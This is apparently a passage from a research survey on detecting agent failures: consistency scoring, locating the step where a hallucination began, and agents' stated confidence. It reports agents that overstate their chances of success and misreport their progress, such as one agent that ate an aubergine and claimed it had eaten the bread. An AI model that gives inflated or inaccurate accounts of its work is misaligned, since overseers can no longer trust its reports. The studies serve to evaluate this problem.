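The choice of turns can reverse a score's meaning. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the average sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.725 over all turns but 0.228 on the first turn alone. Reversing the first-turn score would raise its AUROC to 0.772, but a developer would need labelled runs to know to reverse it. A rule chosen with labels from one domain might still fail in another. For GPT-4o-mini on retail, holding back the runs that contained the least confident turns raised the success rate of the rest. On telecom, the same rule did worse than holding back runs at random.

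Token probabilities are also of little use when an agent writes every call confidently, because they then barely differ between runs. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) groups runs by token entropy and reports that probability-based scorers had an AUROC of about 0.5 on the runs with the lowest entropy.

### Counting turns as a baseline

Successful runs tend to be shorter, so Bouchard and Chauhan also tested a baseline that gives higher scores to runs with fewer turns. Its AUROC averaged 0.66 over the fifteen τ²-bench cells, compared with 0.68 for TER, 0.64 for ASC and 0.59 for P(True). The turn count reached 0.78 for MiniMax-M3 on airline, higher than any of the other scorers, but only 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom.

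This is a serious challenge to the methods that need more computation. The turn count needs no extra computation and, like the scores, is available when the run ends. The researchers compared it with the scores but did not combine them, so it isn't clear how much a consistency score adds once the length of the run is known. The baseline results cover only τ²-bench, so there is no similar comparison for P(True)'s good results on BFCL.

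A predictor can also achieve a good AUROC by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor for programming tasks that reached an AUROC of 0.841 using only what was known before the agent started. Bouchard and Chauhan scored one reference run per task, so each pair in their AUROC compares runs of two different tasks. Resampling a hard task may produce varied outcomes whether the reference run succeeded or failed. A difficulty score still helps a company decide which customers to send to a person, but it can't help an agent choose between two attempts at the same request.

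### When runs agree on the wrong result

An agent can repeat a mistake across whole runs, just as it can across single tool calls. To measure how often this happens, Bouchard and Chauhan grouped pairs of τ²-bench runs by outcome. The judge labeled 40% of pairs equivalent when both runs failed, compared with 95% when both succeeded and 22% when only one did.

TER averaged 0.96 on tasks that a model solved in all four runs, but only 0.40 both on tasks that it solved some of the time and on tasks that it never solved. TER is therefore good at identifying tasks that an agent can do dependably, but it does little to separate tasks the agent sometimes solves from those it never solves. This does most harm when an agent rarely succeeds, because there are few dependable tasks to identify. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and TER's AUROC there was 0.342. Qwen2.5-7B never solved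 31 of the 50 airline tasks in four attempts, and ASC's AUROC there was 0.22.

### Results for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5

Oh and colleagues tested two stronger models on τ²-bench's retail and telecom tasks, with Kimi-K2.5 simulating the customer. They ran each task once and compared three signals. Two came from the agent's token probabilities, averaged over tokens and turns. For the third, they asked the agent at every turn how likely its current action was to be right, and averaged the answers.

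| Agent and domain | Success rate | AUROC: token likelihood | AUROC: token entropy | AUROC: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.523 to 0.685, which ranges from hardly better than guessing to modestly useful. None of the signals worked for Kimi-K2.5 on retail. Its telecom results are very uncertain because it failed only four of the 114 tasks.

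The two studies got different results for token probabilities on telecom. Bouchard and Chauhan's closest equivalent to token likelihood, LNSP averaged over turns, had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.53 for their five models, while Oh and colleagues obtained 0.62 and 0.65. The studies used different agents and different simulated customers, and either could explain the gap. Their self-assessments also measure different things. When asked once about the finished run, the model can consider later mistakes, whereas an average over turns includes judgements made before those mistakes.

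### How certain are the rankings?

Most rankings within a single cell are uncertain because the samples are small. The typical 95% interval for AUROC was about ±0.10 in cells with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and about ±0.17 in the eight cells with fewer than 20 of either. On airline, the best consistency scorer had a higher AUROC than the best self-assessment for all five models, but the gap was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B, where TER scored 0.868 and stated confidence scored 0.430. TER scored 0.894 with a larger judge model, so that gap probably doesn't depend on the particular judge.

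The simulated customer also makes errors. Barres and colleagues report that its error rate was 40% in the older retail tasks, and its critical error rate was 12%. In telecom, where tools constrain what the customer can do, the rates were 16% and 6%. If a customer gives the wrong order number, the benchmark may record a failure that no inspection of the agent could have predicted. Bouchard and Chauhan used the same customer model for every agent and set its temperature to 0, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the faulty labels.

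The simulated customer also affects the consistency scores, because each resampled run is a new conversation. If the agent words a question differently, the customer may reveal a different detail, which may make the runs diverge. The scores therefore measure the consistency of the agent and customer together. Real customers are likely to vary more than one simulated at temperature 0, so the scores may change in actual use.

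The agents in this study also wrote their tool calls as ordinary text, which made token probabilities available for every model. Most companies use a provider's built-in tool-calling interface, which may not return comparable probabilities. The consistency results seem less sensitive to the format of the tool calls. With GPT-4o-mini on the retail tasks, TER's AUROC was 0.759 with text tool calls and 0.761 with built-in ones.

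### What the scores cost

The main expense of a consistency score is running the agent again. The table gives the extra work per task with three resampled runs.

| Signal | Extra complete runs | Other extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 1 to the agent's model |
| Action consistency | 3 | 0 |
| Final-message consistency | 3 | 6 to a small NLI model |
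| Judged consistency | 3 | 3 to a judge |

GPT-4o-mini took about 13 turns per airline task, so three extra runs required about 39 more calls to the agent's model, plus calls to the simulated customer. The judge added only $0.002 per task, so a developer who has already paid for the extra runs saves little by leaving out TER. More runs would probably help, since TER's average AUROC on τ²-bench rose from 0.63 with one resampled run to 0.68 with three.

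Full resampling is impractical in real time. A customer won't have the same conversation four times, and an agent connected to a live booking system would change the reservation in every run. The method needs a copy of the system and a simulated customer, so it suits testing before release. It also suits tasks such as programming, where an agent can make several attempts in separate copies of the code. Bouchard and Chauhan computed even the scores that need little compute on finished runs, so their results don't show that blocking an action during a run would improve the outcome.

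Resampling only the next action, as in the earlier worked example, would be faster. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this on GPT-4o-mini's airline runs, taking five samples at each of 647 decision points. The best version had an AUROC of 0.588, with only 12 successful runs to learn from. On average, the agent chose the same action name in 92% of the samples. A run can therefore look stable at every turn and still fail, for instance if an argument is wrong or an earlier mistake has already decided the outcome.

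### Learning from earlier runs of the same task

A scorer can do much better if it can compare a run with past successes and failures of the same task. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) converts each action and result into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Its model, Precog-RM, condenses the whole sequence into one shorter list. It averages these condensed lists separately for known successes and known failures of that task, then scores a new run by which average its list is closer to. With about 33 labelled runs per task, Precog-RM reached AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.950 on τ²-bench and 0.873 to 0.923 on multi-turn tasks from BFCL v3.

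These figures aren't comparable with Bouchard and Chauhan's, because Gill and colleagues compared runs of the same task and kept only tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Differences in difficulty between tasks therefore couldn't help their scorer, which makes the result more impressive, but it had labelled attempts that a company won't have when a customer makes a new request. Precog-RM transferred to new tasks within a benchmark when given a few labelled runs of each, but on an unfamiliar benchmark it did no better than an untrained version of the same model.

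Precog-RM can also stop a run early. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of the τ²-bench runs and predicted the outcome correctly in 84% of those cases. On BFCL, it stopped 37% of the runs and was correct in 90% of those cases. This could save computation when a developer trains an agent by repeating the same tasks many times. In live customer service, the harm from wrongly stopping about one in six of the selected runs might outweigh the computation saved.

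## Can a detector find the step where a hallucination began?

A detector can sometimes find the step where a hallucination began, but not reliably. On benchmarks that label one responsible step per failed run, the best language models identify that step at most about half the time, and far less often when the mistake is in a tool call. The signals in the previous section estimate whether a run has failed. Repairing the agent, or having it go back and try again, also requires finding where the run went wrong.

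Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent what two checked bags will cost. The airline charges $30 per bag on its Standard fare and $45 on its Basic fare.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the reservation | Basic fare |
| 2 | Search the policy for "Standard fare baggage fee" | $30 per bag |
| 3 | Calculate 2 × 30 | 60 |
| 4 | Tell the customer that the bags will cost $60 | |

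The right answer is $90, and the agent gave $60. Comparing the two shows that the run failed, but not that the agent went wrong at step 2, when it searched for the wrong fare. The arithmetic at step 3 is correct, and the final message agrees with the policy text the agent retrieved. If the agent tried again from step 3, it would get $60 again.

In the AgentHallu benchmark, Liu and colleagues define the responsible step by what a correction would change:

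*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *y*(τ) ≠ *y*\* and *y*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = *y*\*

Here τ is the original run, *y*(τ) is its answer, *y*\* is the right answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run produced by replacing step *t* with a correct one and continuing from there. Correcting the search at step 2 would lead to the right answer, $90. Correcting only the message at step 4 would too, so the definition takes the earliest such step.

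### How people labelled the steps

AgentHallu contains 693 trajectories, of which 443 end in a hallucinated answer. Liu and colleagues produced the trajectories with seven agent frameworks: SmolAgents, OpenDeepSearch, OpenManus, OctoTools, Magentic-One, OWL and function-calling agents. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 powered most of the agents. The questions cover world knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use. The trajectories average 7.6 steps, and the longest has 43.

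The researchers built a taxonomy by describing the faults they saw in 140 pilot trajectories and merging similar descriptions. The taxonomy has five categories and 14 sub-categories.

| Category | Sub-categories | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Introducing a false fact; setting subgoals that don't fit the task | 67 |
| Retrieval | Searching for the wrong thing; retrieving false material; misrepresenting material in a summary | 82 |
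| Reasoning | Faulty reasoning about facts, mathematics, science or general tasks | 118 |
| Human interaction | Building on wrong information from the user | 73 |
| Tool use | Omitting a required call; giving wrong arguments; making conflicting calls in parallel; making an unnecessary call | 103 |

A hallucination's category depends on where the error began. The mislabelled regions in the AgentHallu example described earlier count as a planning hallucination, even though the wrong labels also ended up in a tool call.

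Ten graduate-level annotators labelled the runs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first drafted worked solutions from the question and the right answer. Language models then proposed steps where the hallucination might have begun, for the annotators to verify. For each proposed step, an annotator judged whether it introduced an error that distorted the result or passed on an earlier error. If it passed one on, the annotator traced that error back to its origin. Before discussion, the annotators agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases, on the category of hallucination in 81.9% and on the step where it began in 77.9%. They then discussed their disagreements until they all agreed.

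The proposals may have influenced the annotators' labels, as in the other studies that showed annotators a model's opinion. Liu and colleagues then also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the labels may favour the way those two models solve problems.

### Why tool errors are the hardest to locate

The researchers gave 13 models the question and the whole trajectory, but not the correct answer, and asked them whether the trajectory contained a hallucination and, if so, at which step it began. Five models were proprietary: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other eight were open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. The table shows the share of hallucinated runs in which each model named the right step.

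| Category | Random | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of the five proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 9.6% | 31.3% | 25.4% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | 8.8% | 26.8% | 45.1% | 30.5% | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | 10.3% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 44.9% | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | 7.4% | 39.7% | 50.7% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| Tool use | 7.2% | 4.9% | 14.6% | 19.4% | 11.6% |
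| All | 8.7% | 32.7% | 41.1% | 33.4% | 35.7% |

The open-weight models found the correct step in only 10.9% of cases on average. GPT-5 was the best of all 13 models at deciding whether a run contained a hallucination, but the worst of the five proprietary models at finding the step. It classified only 70.6% of the runs correctly, while a detector that labeled every run as hallucinated would have scored 64%.

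In tool use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result but found only 20 of the 103 responsible steps. GPT-5 found five, fewer than random guessing would on average. Vague labels probably don't explain these results, because the annotators' initial agreement on the step was higher in tool use (85.4%) than in any other domain. Liu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to track the state of the environment through a series of calls. Omitted calls are also hard to locate because the log contains no faulty text where the call should have been. The annotators could also consult the reference solution, which a deployed detector wouldn't have.

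The step where a hallucination began is harder to find in longer runs. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of hallucinated runs with at most five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary failures. Liu and colleagues removed from the dataset every trajectory on which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B agreed on both the verdict and the step, which must have excluded many easy cases. The filter may also have affected the ranking, because it used only four of the tested models, not including Claude.

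### What newer models have changed

AgentHallu's definition follows an earlier benchmark, Who&When. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced that benchmark, which was built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. At best, GPT-4o correctly named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in 14.2%. When given the whole log at once, it did worse than chance at naming the step in shorter logs.

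Models have since improved a great deal on those shorter logs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 126 of the Who&When failures, again showing them the whole log at once. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45.2% of the runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. GPT-4o had scored about 13% on the same part of the dataset in 2025. The newer test differs in some details, such as a limit of 1,500 characters per step, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than thirty points. With 126 runs, each score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so these results don't reliably rank the leading models.

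All 126 runs come from automatically generated teams of agents and have at most ten steps. Zhao and colleagues left out the other 58 failures, which come from the hand-built Magentic-One system and have logs of up to 130 steps. In 2025, every method's accuracy on the longest of those logs was close to zero. A developer can't use results on ten-step logs to predict how well a current model would do on a hundred-step log.

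A judge model does much better when it is given the step to examine. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses snapshots of an agent's situation at risky moments. One model chooses the next action, and a second model judges that choice. As the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) recognised 89.5% of the clearly hallucinated actions. That figure doesn't count false alarms on sound actions, and there seem to be no published scores for newer models.

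### Checking a run piece by piece

If judging a known step is easier than finding an unknown one, a detector should do better when it checks each step separately. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing a model the trajectory one step at a time and stopping at the first step it labeled a hallucination. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's accuracy when reading whole trajectories. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 35.9%. Checking step by step increased GPT-5's token use from 7,400 to about 25,500 per trajectory.

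The largest reported gain comes from Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, testing its own system on the TRAIL benchmark. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal et al., 2025), from the evaluation company Patronus AI, labels every error in 148 logs rather than one responsible step per run. The logs contain 841 errors and come from agents working on GAIA's research questions and SWE-bench's programming tasks. TRAIL's error types separate hallucinations in text from those about tools, such as an invented tool result. Deepchecks' paper, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym et al., 2026), ran newer models on TRAIL. Its system has GPT-5.4 grade each model call and tool call separately, adds some checks of the whole run, and then translates the results into TRAIL's error types.

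| Method | Right place: GAIA | Right place: SWE-bench | Right place and type: GAIA | Right place and type: SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole log at once | 54.6% | 23.8% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole log at once | 29.2% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in the Deepchecks system | 82.3% | 86.0% | 61.6% | 63.8% |

Madvil and colleagues define these figures as the share of a detector's flags that match a labelled error, so they don't measure how many errors the detector missed. In TRAIL, 575 of the 1,987 recorded calls and other operations contain an error, so a random flag would land on one about 29% of the time. When it read the whole log at once, GPT-5.4 did no better than that on GAIA and much worse on SWE-bench. A likely reason is that it had trouble citing the right entry in a log of several hundred thousand tokens, even when it detected the error. The Deepchecks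 system avoids this problem because each grade is already tied to a specific call. Part of its advantage may therefore come from linking errors to the right call rather than from detecting them better, though that would still be useful to a developer.

The labels are also inconsistent. Madvil and colleagues found a log in which an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators marked the error in the tool's record at two steps and in the model's record at the next two.

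Dividing the check into different kinds of work may help as well. Zhang, Belcak and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, split hallucination detection into four stages and tested each one on its own:

1. Claim decomposition: split the text into separate claims.
2. Evidence finding: pick out the source passages that bear on each claim.
3. Evidence evaluation: decide whether those passages support the claim.
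4. Hallucination localisation: mark the part of the text that is wrong.

Every model tested did considerably better when it checked in several stages than when it gave a single verdict. The main weakness was finding evidence, which improved substantially with training on the benchmark's examples. The 12,000 test cases involve summarisation, question answering and style transfer, so they don't show how well the stages would work on an agent's log. The baggage example suggests that finding evidence would matter there too. A checker that picks out only the $30 fee will find the agent's price well supported. It also has to pick out the fare in the reservation, three steps before the answer.

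On the Who&When logs, Zhao and colleagues found that step-by-step questioning and similar alternatives rarely beat showing the model the whole log at once. Those logs are short, and a strong model may gain more from seeing the whole run than from examining each step on its own.

### Is there always one responsible step?

Experts often disagree about which steps to blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Some of the disagreement is about method. For example, one expert may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks that starting with code was reasonable.

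In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. They had models analyse each log several times, ranked the steps by how often the models blamed them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, against 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. The argument is persuasive, but some disagreements may be oversights rather than differences of perspective, since the long logs averaged 33 steps and an expert trying to mark every fault in one could easily have missed some. The score of 0.44 also suggests that long logs remain difficult however they are scored.

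The definition becomes uncertain when a run contains several errors. Suppose the baggage agent searches for the wrong fare, notices, repeats the search correctly, and later charges for three bags instead of two. The wrong search did no harm. However, Zhang and colleagues define the correction in Who&When so that all later steps also become correct. Correcting the search would then remove the counting error too, and the rule would identify the search as the cause of the failure because it came first. If the agent instead continued as usual after the correction, it would probably still miscount, and the rule would identify the miscount as the cause.

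Errors can also combine. If the agent used the $30 fee and charged for four bags, the total would be $120, and correcting only one of the mistakes would still leave it wrong. If it used the $30 fee and charged for three bags, the two mistakes would cancel out and give the right price, $90. A benchmark that checks only the answer would record this as a success and wouldn't mark either step as an error.

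*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines the decisive error differently, as the one after which failure becomes inevitable. This excludes mistakes the agent recovers from. But an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same position, so it is hard to tell from a single log whether failure was inevitable. A tester could rerun the agent several times from each step and look for the sharpest fall in its success rate, though this would take considerable compute. In *ASCon* (2026), the detector returns a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of error. That suits the case of the wrong fee and the wrong count better than any rule that picks only one of the two errors.

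### Reading a finished run or watching a live one

A detector that reads a finished trajectory can use everything that happened after the error. During testing, a developer can also give it the right answer, which raised GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy on the shorter logs in Who&When from 15.3% to 25.5%. Such a detector can be useful even when it is often wrong about single runs. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that was most often at fault, so a developer would at least have known which agent to work on first.

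A live detector has access only to the steps taken so far. AgentHallu's step-by-step method works under this limit, because the model judges each step without access to later ones. GPT-5's 42.7% suggests that hindsight is not essential, but that figure covers only runs that contained a hallucination. In actual use, false alarms on runs without hallucinations would matter just as much. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it would interrupt about 40% of ten-step runs that had no hallucinations.

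The order of events can also determine whether anyone could have caught an error in time. In the baggage example, the Basic fare was already in the log when the agent searched for the Standard fee, so a live detector could have flagged the search before the agent quoted a price. If the agent had searched the policy before looking up the reservation, the search would have seemed reasonable until the reservation showed the Basic fare.

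Some tool errors are easier to catch while the agent is running because the log contains the evidence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,800 agent replies, 1,200 of which contain planted hallucinations. In some of these, the agent cites a tool call that never happened, reports the wrong number of results, or changes a value that a tool returned. Comparing the reply with the log would reveal these errors, but it would not flag an error in the baggage agent's reply, because the $30 fee is in the log.

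Errors that leave no such contradiction are much harder to catch. Zhao and colleagues altered real programming logs so that a step relied on an outdated version of a file, then tested detectors that had to work while the run was still in progress. With false alarms limited to 5%, the detectors caught between 6% and 12% of the planted errors. The researchers treat this result only as a diagnostic, partly because nobody has confirmed that the alterations resemble real faults.

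Other live methods warn that a run is in trouble without naming a step. A quarter of the way through each programming run, a predictor that used the links between steps reached an AUROC of 0.742, but a model that used only the size of the run so far reached 0.794. The quarter mark can be identified only after a run has ended. On the customer-service runs, no predictor reached 0.70 at any point.

This kind of warning may suit long written reasoning better than a search for one faulty step. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats hallucination as a state that develops as the reasoning comes to depend on unsupported claims, and argues that the model's internal activations reflect that state. A detector based on this idea would update its estimate as the model writes, and the system could intervene when the estimate became too high, even if no single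 sentence was clearly to blame.

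## How far can an agent's own stated confidence be believed?

An agent's stated confidence is usually too high to use as a probability, especially on hard tasks. It is often better than chance at ranking correct outputs above incorrect ones, but how much better depends on the model and the task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three leading models from late 2025 each reviewed finished programming work by agents running on that same model. On average, they estimated a 61% to 77% chance that the work was correct, but only 22% to 35% of it was correct.

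### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task, and automatic tests determined which attempts succeeded. For each attempt, other agents running the same model estimated

P(IS) = P(the agent succeeds on task *t* | *I*)

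where IS stands for "I succeed" and *I* is the information available to the assessing agent. Before the attempt, the assessor had the task description and the original code. After it, the assessor also had the finished patch.

| Model and success rate | When and how asked | Mean estimate | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
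| | After, told to find bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Using each model's success rate as its confidence on every task would give Brier scores between 0.17 and 0.23, better than any in the table. Overconfidence was also more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so they could differ little between hard and easy tasks.

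All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, although the later assessors had more information. The differences are too small to be sure of. For Claude, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. One agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The assessor that saw only the task gave the agent a 45% chance of success, because it might not know the exact name of a key in Chromium. The assessor that read the patch found its logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

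None of the assessors could run the code, so these results describe confidence based on reading alone. A working agent can often run its own tests, which may give its confidence a better basis.

### Losing confidence halfway

The researchers also showed assessors the record of an attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, the last of which is below its true success rate. From the first check to the last, GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

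The drop in confidence was a poor signal for when to stop, because it was not concentrated in failing attempts. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded (by 0.46) than in those that failed (by 0.38). GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so its estimates moved closer to the overall success rate without getting better at distinguishing successes from failures. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but that figure is based on only 22 successes.

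Claude's estimate returned to 61% when the assessor saw a finished patch. The estimates may therefore have depended on whether the patch looked complete, as nearly all do at the end and hardly any do halfway through.

### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Kaddour and colleagues found that an ordinary reviewer prompt, which asks whether a patch is correct, led assessors to list the patch's good points and rarely try to refute it. Their alternative prompt told assessors to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate. They compared the two on a failed patch for the book catalogue OpenLibrary. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. The bug-finding reviewer discovered that a later function would still drop the new field, and estimated 25%.

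The new prompt reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also reduced the share of failed attempts that received an estimate of at least 0.7 from 72% to 45%. But each review took about 23 steps instead of 13 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

On a benchmark where most attempts fail, any prompt that lowers every estimate will improve calibration. This seems to explain all of GPT's improvement, since its estimates fell by nearly the same amount for successful patches (0.11) as for failed ones (0.12). Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to observed success, reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01 without extra review, although chance alone would usually produce a larger error on 100 new tasks. Both fitting this correction and testing whether the prompt helps require runs with known outcomes. On easy tasks, where most patches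 are right, the same drop in confidence could make calibration worse.

The results for the other two models are more promising. Claude's estimates fell by 0.16 for failed patches and 0.08 for successful ones, and Gemini's fell by 0.18 and 0.05. The larger drops for failed patches suggest that the prompt exposed some real faults, though neither model's difference is statistically significant.

Asking several models offers limited protection against overconfidence. When asked with the standard prompt before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When told to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct. Having one model review another's patches did not remove the overconfidence. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence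 was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's.

### How tools affect confidence

Using tools may make an agent's confidence more realistic with some tools but not others. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training to use it. The tool was web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. To keep the comparison fair, the paper averaged stated confidence over questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions.

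| Questions | Tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tools' feedback. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error message, so the agent can see that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, even when the results don't help. A query about Die Rhöner Säuwäntzt would bring up text about the band whether or not that text answers the question, and an agent may trust its answer because it searched.

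The explanation is plausible, but the experiment always paired search with factual questions and Python with mathematics, so the subject could account for part of the difference. The model was also tiny by current standards. Even the lowest average confidence in the table was 86% (0.859), and all of those answers were wrong.

### Are newer models better judges of themselves?

Rabanser and colleagues provide the longest comparison over time, covering models from early 2024 to mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, calibration improved but discrimination did not. On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, discrimination generally improved too. Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both benchmarks. Calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse on harder GAIA tasks.

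A model's calibration can improve simply because it succeeds more often. If a model always states 90% confidence and its success rate rises from 40% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 0.5 to 0.1. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This is what one would expect if stated confidence varies less than difficulty does. A model's calibration on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its calibration on a harder or easier one.

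Model developers publish little on this subject. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of every major frontier model since GPT-4 and found that GPT-4's was the last to include calibration curves. Some later reports give accuracy on factual questions, but none compares the model's confidence with its correctness.

Outside researchers have tested several models from 2026, with mixed results. *AgentTime* (2026) asked programming agents to predict their own scores on ProgramBench, which grades programs with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and their predictions correlated only weakly with their results. The paper also tested two newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored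 below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than ten points. Both correctly judged that their work on the PHP language's source code had gone badly, but still predicted scores of about 70%. The actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

Agents that answer questions differ between companies in a similar way. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories. When GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more, its stated confidence averaged about 98, but only about 82% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same range, and became mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence. Across all six laboratories, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80, so they would have passed a threshold of 0.8, like the one Cleanlab used for its own scorer.

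The same models can look very well calibrated on simpler tasks that involve no agent. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy when it judged whether portraits were real or AI-generated. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.066 to 0.075 for three recent Claude models that classified texts. But more capable models aren't always better calibrated as agents. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found that a frontier model was more accurate than a model with 32 billion parameters but had a higher calibration error (0.248 versus 0.125).

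### Agents that misjudge what they have done

An agent may be wrong about what has already happened, as well as about whether it will succeed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes and offices. Eight recent models controlled a character in tasks such as closing a door and sitting down, or finding bread and eating it. The simulator sometimes interfered without sending an error message, for example by making the character drop an object. About half of the 800 runs included at least one such disturbance.

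During each run, the models reported which requirements they had met so far and how confident they were. In the later stages, they overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's stated confidence averaged 96% to 97% at every stage. The most common mistakes included reporting progress after a step that had achieved nothing. One model that had to wash its face and eat bread picked up an aubergine and ate that instead of the bread. It reported progress after each step, with 99% and 96% confidence, and wrote that it inferred the bread had been eaten.

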